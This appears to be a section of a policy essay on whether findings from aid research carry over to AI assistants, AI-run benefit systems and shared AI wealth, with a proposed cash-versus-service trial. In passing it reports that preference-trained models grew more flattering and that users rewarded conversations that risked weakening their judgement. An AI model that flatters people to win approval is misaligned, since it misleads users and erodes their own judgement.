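Researchers disagree about whether oil itself weakens democracy. In *The Oil Curse* (2012), Michael Ross reports that oil states are 50% more likely than other countries to be autocracies. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), by Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, followed countries over many decades and found no such effect. Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that the harm appeared only after the 1970s, when many governments took control of their oil from foreign companies. If they are right, Deaton's concern about aid applies to oil too, and a sovereign wealth fund holding AI shares could be just as harmful in a country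 with weak institutions.

Norway avoided this, but it was a stable democracy before it found oil. It also still needs its citizens' work and taxes, so its success doesn't show what would happen if their labour lost its value.

Alaska is the best-known example of sharing oil money as cash. The state created a fund in 1976 and has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. In 1999, 83% of voters rejected a plan to spend some of the fund's earnings on government. But after oil prices fell, the governor vetoed about half of the money for the 2016 dividend. The state's supreme court upheld the veto in 2017 because the constitution protects the fund's capital but not the payments. The dividend was $1,000 in both 1982 and 2025, but in 2025 that bought only about a third as much.

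By June 2026 the Alaska Permanent Fund held $91.9 billion, or about $124,000 for each resident. If Alaskans had owned that money individually, politicians couldn't have cut their income just by leaving it out of the budget. They could also have kept their shares if they moved away, whereas only residents qualify for the dividend. But anyone who sold their share in the 1980s might have nothing left, and a child born today would have nothing unless the state set aside more capital for her. The US government's $1,000 contribution to Trump Accounts, for example, is only for children born from 2025 to 2028.

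## Which findings carry over to AI provision

Aid agencies often have to judge whether a programme that worked in one country will work in another. Applying aid research to AI raises the same question, but the kind of provider changes as well as the place.

### Checking what a mechanism needs

In *The Generalizability Puzzle* (Stanford Social Innovation Review, 2017), Mary Ann Bates and Rachel Glennerster describe a way to judge whether a finding will carry over to a new place. They start with the mechanism, the reason people responded as they did, and list the conditions it depends on. They then check whether those conditions hold in the new place, how much evidence there is that people generally behave this way, and whether someone there could run the programme well.

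For example, Rwanda's government wanted to know whether to copy a Kenyan programme that showed pupils a ten-minute video and statistics on HIV among older men. In Kenya, the number of teenage girls who became pregnant by older men fell by more than 60%. The programme could only work if girls didn't already know that older men are riskier partners, and a two-week survey found that most Rwandan girls did know. But pupils greatly overestimated the overall risk. In the survey, 42% thought that more than a fifth of men in their twenties had HIV, when the true figure was below 2%. Accurate statistics might therefore have made girls less careful, so Bates and Glennerster's organisation advised against the programme without running a trial.

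The same method can show that very different places are alike in the way that matters. Trials in Kenya and India helped inspire a successful tutoring programme in Chicago, because in all three places some pupils had fallen far behind the material their teachers were covering. So aid research may still be relevant to chatbots, even though they are very different from food aid.

A sound mechanism can still fail in practice. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Harnessing AI for Good Requires a Systems Approach* describes a $180 million programme in Peru that put laptops in schools. An evaluation of 318 primary schools found that the programme either had no effect on learning or made it worse. The organisation also tested computer training for over 1,100 young Kenyans, and the training didn't raise employment or earnings when it wasn't linked to employers.

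### How much results vary within aid

Results vary a lot even between similar aid programmes. Vivalt (2019), in *How Much Can We Generalize From Impact Evaluations?*, collected 635 evaluations of 20 kinds of programme and tested how well some results predict others. For a typical programme and outcome, the predicted direction of a similar study's effect is correct 67% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The typical error is more than twice the size of the average effect. Chance differences between samples explain about 9% of the variation, so most of it comes from differences between programmes, places or methods.

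Some findings carry over much better than others. Conditional cash transfers raise school enrolment so reliably that predictions of the effect's direction are right at least 90% of the time, while for most effects of microfinance they are barely better than a coin toss. In the published version of the paper (2020), government programmes also had smaller effects than those run by academics or charities, even after accounting for sample size. A small AI pilot that researchers supervise closely may therefore show larger benefits than a national service would deliver.

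The effects of unconditional cash also seem to carry over from one poorer country to another. *Unconditional Cash Transfers* (Crosta, Karlan and colleagues, 2024) combined 115 studies of 72 programmes in 34 low- and middle-income countries. The effects were very similar in rural and non-rural areas, and in richer and poorer countries within that group. But cash increased the share of people working in these countries, whereas the $1,000 monthly payments in Texas and Illinois reduced it, so a finding that holds across many poorer countries may not hold in a much richer one.

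One risk of looking for mechanisms is that people can invent a plausible one for almost any result. In an interview with Wiblin and Harris (2018), *Eva Vivalt's research suggests social science findings don't generalize*, Vivalt said she was "quite skeptical of most of the stories" about why a programme worked in one place and failed in another, because people often make them up afterwards. It's safer to write down the conditions a mechanism depends on before seeing the new results.

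Larger trials don't solve the problem either, as Boyarsky, Egami and Namkoong (2026), in *A Sensitivity Framework for Assessing External Validity*, explain. Suppose researchers measure how much more felt autonomy people get from cash than from a service of the same cost. They run one trial with a standard service that people could also buy elsewhere, and another with a tailored service that nobody else sells. The advantage of cash is 0.1 standard deviations in the trial of the standard service and 0.4 in the trial of the tailored one. If the two features have separate effects that add up, the advantage is

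$$\tau = 0.1 + a\,t + b\,s,$$

where $t$ is 1 if the service is tailored and $s$ is 1 if it has no substitute. The trials show that $a+b=0.3$, but not how much of this is due to each feature. For a tailored service that does have substitutes, the advantage is $0.1+a$, which could be 0.4 (if $a=0.3$) or $-0.1$ (if $a=-0.2$). Recruiting more people would measure the 0.3 more precisely but wouldn't separate $a$ from $b$. An assumption could narrow the range. If neither feature can change the result by more than 0.2, then $a$ is between 0.1 and 0.2, and the advantage is between 0.2 and 0.3.

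Boyarsky and colleagues tried to predict the effect of microcredit in Bosnia from trials in six other countries. Their model had nine terms for how lending differed between countries, but six trials allow at most five independent comparisons. Predicting the effects of AI provision is harder still, because trials in which people ran every programme can't show what difference an AI provider makes. That part of any prediction has to come from reasoning about mechanisms.

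### Seven claims from aid research

In the table, a claim is "likely" to carry over if the conditions it requires hold in all three roles of AI. It is "conditional" if whether they hold depends on something one can check, and "doubtful" if the evidence is weak even for aid or one of the conditions may well not hold.

| Claim | What it needs | AI assistant | AI that administers benefits | Sharing AI wealth | Verdict |
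|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipients know their needs better than providers do | Knowledge that the provider lacks | Yes for goals, less often for how to reach them | Yes, especially after a sudden change such as illness | Yes for spending, less so for investing | Conditional: people know their goals better than the best means |
| Cash is as good as goods when markets work | People can buy the same thing and would buy at least as much | Only if someone sells a similar service | No, since nobody sells a rival decision | Yes for shares or compute that people can sell, no for widely shared control | Conditional: there must be something to buy |
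| Conditions exclude people who fail them | The provider withholds support, and some people can't or won't comply | Yes, if access depends on something like sharing data | Yes, and software can check everyone | Yes, if payments depend on something like training | Likely: it follows from the rule |
| Labels act as endorsements | People trust the provider's judgement | Often | Only if claimants see and trust the message | Only if people trust the government or company | Conditional: trust varies |
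| Providers misjudge what recipients want | Providers guess instead of asking | Less often, because an assistant can ask | Yes, because officials still write the rules | Yes, because politicians or companies choose what to give | Conditional: asking can reduce the error |
| Unrestricted aid raises felt autonomy | People notice and value the extra choice | Unclear, because advice can also steer choices | Unclear, because an unexplained decision could cancel the gain | Plausible, but long-term payments may make people feel less in control | Doubtful: the evidence from aid is weak |
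| Recipients need power over the provider | The provider can change or stop something people rely on | Yes, unless they can easily switch | Yes | Yes | Likely: good intentions don't remove the need |

The claim about conditions follows almost from arithmetic alone, but there is no reason to expect the proportions found in Malawi elsewhere. AI could make exclusion more common by making checks cheap. Software that checked every family every month would remove the kind of leniency Ecuador showed, unless someone deliberately built it in.

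The claim about power depends less on trials, because it follows from Pettit's argument about favour. But researchers still need evidence on which arrangements give people power. The freedom to switch assistants, for example, gives less power to someone who can't take years of records with her.

The effects of labels are harder to predict. Crosta and colleagues found that cash programmes presented as being for children or food increased food consumption and psychological well-being more than other cash programmes did, but not school enrolment or children's growth. These messages weren't randomly assigned, so the programmes may have differed in other ways. An assistant's endorsement could influence people more than a leaflet's, because the assistant can answer objections. But a user can also ask the assistant for its reasons, which the parents in Morocco couldn't do with a picture of a classroom.

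Felt autonomy gets the lowest verdict because the aid evidence doesn't clearly show that unrestricted aid generally makes recipients feel more autonomous. Cash recipients in Shapiro's study thought better of the charity but didn't feel more in charge of their lives, and Kenyans receiving a twelve-year income felt less in control. It is also unclear what "unrestricted" would mean for an AI assistant. An assistant that discusses any topic gives people more options than one that only covers farming, but it can also influence more of their decisions.

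### What an AI knows about people's preferences, and how it changes them

One of the best arguments for giving people cash instead of goods is that providers don't know what people want. This argument could be weaker for AI, because an assistant may have talked with someone every day for a year, while an aid official may never meet the people who get the parcels.

But detailed information about someone doesn't reliably predict what she'll choose. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had 530 people from 52 countries talk with four AI models and rank them. GPT-4o then played each person, using their demographic details, values and stated wishes for how AI should behave. When it was given the person's real conversations, it picked their favourite model 40% of the time. When it held its own conversations in their place, it did so 32% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. No method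 could be expected to score 100%, because the favourite implied by people's own ratings matched their own ranking only 69% of the time.

GPT-4o is an old model, and current ones would probably do better, but participants also preferred being asked. They gave methods that ask for their preferences an average of 74 out of 100 for usefulness, comfort and autonomy, compared with 53 for methods that infer them from sources such as chat history or psychological traits. An assistant wouldn't have to keep asking the same questions. When people saw what they had written two years earlier about how AI should behave, 92% said it still reflected their preferences, though almost half made some edits.

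Tailoring software also takes little extra work. An agency that packed a different food box for every family would have to pay for the extra labor, while Kirk and colleagues could adapt a model to each user with a short learned code. But the gain was small. People chose the individually adapted model's first answer 32% of the time, and the first answer from a model trained on everyone's pooled preferences 28% of the time. After longer conversations, the difference in how often people ranked each model first could easily have been due to chance. Individual tailoring probably matters more when the answer depends on facts about the person, such as the terms of their lease. Both kinds of training also made the models more flattering and more inclined to act like a friend, which people rewarded with higher ratings.

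An assistant can also change what people want. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 2,028 British adults talked with an AI model every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly varied how strongly the model tried to build a relationship. At first, people rated the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale, but by the last session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Over the same period, people became sadder when conversations ended, and this sadness grew faster with the friendlier versions. Those versions also made people more likely to say they would seek AI companionship in future. Their psychological and social health didn't improve.

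The budget model behind the cash benchmark takes preferences as given, which is a problem if an assistant can change them. If a woman would pay $10 a month for an assistant before trying it and $40 afterwards, she may have discovered how useful it is, or the assistant may have created a want she would not otherwise have had. Researchers should therefore record her goals before she starts and check later whether the assistant helped her reach them. If her goals have changed, they should ask her why, since people also change their minds for good reasons.

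### Services without substitutes, shared by millions

Cash is useful only if there is something to buy. If no good AI assistant supports a woman's language, $20 a month won't get her one. The provider then has a good reason to supply one directly. But she would have no other good assistant to switch to, so she needs more power over the provider than someone with five to choose from.

Recipients cannot buy a substitute for AI that administers benefits. Giving them money to find a different fraud check, for example, makes no sense, so the useful lessons come from research on targeting and accountability.

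The number of people who depend on one system also changes the effect of a mistake. Suppose 1,000 caseworkers each handle 1,000 people and wrongly reject 1% of them, making 10,000 mistakes in total. A widow rejected by one caseworker might be accepted by another. If a single system makes the same number of mistakes, it could reject every widow whose lease is in her late husband's name, in every office. But one repair could help all of them, and the pattern is easier to find if someone publishes the data.

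Advice can also lose its benefits when many people receive it. The Kenyan car wash owner who followed an AI's suggestion to sell cold drinks may have gained partly because his rivals didn't sell them. If every car wash in town got the same suggestion, they would have to share the customers. A trial with a few hundred businesses spread over a large area would miss this effect, just as small cash trials miss effects on prices.

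An AI service may have no planned end. This makes some lost skills less important, but it also removes the point at which an aid agency would normally prepare people to manage alone. A company can raise its price, withdraw a model or change how it behaves while the service continues, so people may need notice of changes as much as notice of an ending.

### A trial with cash, choice and withdrawal

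Suppose a charity wants to give people on low incomes an AI assistant that helps with work, bills and official letters, at a cost of $20 a month. It could first ask everyone to choose between a year of the service and $20 a month in cash. A lottery would then put people into four equal groups. One group gets the service, another gets the cash, and another gets whatever they chose. The last group gets nothing during the trial but can have the service afterwards. People would know in advance that their choice had a one-in-four chance of deciding what they got, which gives them a reason to answer honestly.

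A trial that randomly assigned one group to the service and another to cash, and let a third group choose, would test whether people benefit from making the choice themselves, which Shapiro's experiment couldn't. Suppose each group has 930 people and 60% of people prefer the service. About 558 of those assigned to the service would get what they wanted, as would about 372 of those assigned to cash. These 930 people could then be compared with the 930 in the choice group, who have the same mix of preferences but got what they wanted by choosing it. Any systematic difference between the two should come from having made the choice.

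The figure of 930 comes from the size of the effect that the trial should be able to detect, here the 0.13 standard deviations from Shapiro's autonomy index. If each group has $n$ people, the difference between two group averages has a standard error of $\sqrt{2/n}$ standard deviations. For an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5% significance level, the effect must be $1.96+0.84=2.80$ times that standard error. So

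$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2}{0.13^2} = \frac{15.68}{0.0169} \approx 930.$$

Four groups would need about 3,720 people in total. Testing three main comparisons, with a simple correction for the added risk of a false positive, would raise the number per group to about 1,240. Detecting an effect half as large would take four times as many people.

These numbers include only people who complete the final survey. Shapiro reached 96% of participants again, so a trial with the same response rate would need to recruit about 970 people per group. But in *Living with AI Companions* (2026), a study of users of the chatbot service Character.AI, only 37% answered the second survey about a year later. At that rate, each group would need about 2,500 people, and those who stayed might differ from those who left. Paying people to answer the final survey would probably be cheaper than recruiting so many more.

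Setting the amount of cash is also difficult. Once a company has built an assistant, serving one more person may cost very little. If that cost is $2 a month, the charity can compare the assistant with $2 in cash to learn whether the service is good value, but it will learn little about how a sum large enough to matter affects agency. The charity could use McIntosh and Zeitlin's method, with amounts of cash ranging from the cost of serving one more user to the full retail price.

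A trial of one assistant gives a precise estimate only for that assistant, however many people take part. It would be better to divide the service group between several assistants with different designs, such as one that gives answers and one that gives hints, though comparing the designs with each other would require more people. The charity should also record every update, or it won't know which version it tested.

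### Taking the service away

After a year, the cash and the service would stop, and the researchers would test people again a few weeks and several months later. A short-term version of this test already exists. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) let some people use GPT-5 while they practised fractions, then removed it without warning. In an experiment with 585 people, those who had used AI solved 71% of the remaining problems, while those who had worked without it solved 77%. Participants who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers solved 65%, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints or explanations. People chose how to use the AI, so the gap between these users may partly reflect their motivation.

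A fifteen-minute session of fraction problems can't show what happens after a year. People might lose more skill, or they might keep things they learned from the assistant. The charity could give a random half of the service group a month's notice before withdrawing the assistant, along with help finding an alternative, and give the other half only a few days' notice. Comparing the two halves would show how much a provider can reduce the harm by preparing people to leave. The charity shouldn't withdraw help that someone needs to stay safe, such as reminders to take medicine, until a replacement is in place.

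### What to measure besides satisfaction

Sharma and colleagues found that users gave more thumbs up to conversations that risked weakening their judgement, so satisfaction is a poor guide. The Center for Global Development, The Agency Fund and J-PAL propose four levels of evaluation for AI in development, which Innovations for Poverty Action summarises: whether the model works, whether people use the product, whether their behaviour changes and whether their lives improve. Agency can count as one of those improvements, but only if researchers measure it directly.

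| Measure | How to collect it |
|---|---|
| Progress on people's own goals | Record goals before the lottery, then ask about progress and regret a year later |
| Knowledge of options | Ask people what they could do about a real problem, such as an eviction notice, and check for missing or false options |
| Ability without the service | Give everyone the same tasks with no AI, and record both success and giving up |
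| Control over their own lives | Report this separately from opinions of the provider |
| Dependence | Ask how much money people would need to go a month without the service, and how distressed they would be |
| Contact with other people | Ask about time with friends and relatives before, during and after the trial |
| Power over the provider | Test whether people can get a mistake corrected, refuse a change or leave with their records |

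Several of these measures need careful interpretation. If people would want a lot of money to go without the service, it could be very useful or habit-forming, or they could have nothing else available, so researchers should also find out which alternatives people have. Someone may spend less time with relatives because she no longer needs their help with forms, which both she and they might welcome.

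Recipients' power over the provider is the easiest to leave out of a trial, because the trial can run smoothly without anyone needing to use that power. The researchers could test it by asking every participant to get one error in their records corrected, then recording how many succeeded, how many gave up and how long it took. They could run the same test with people who received cash.
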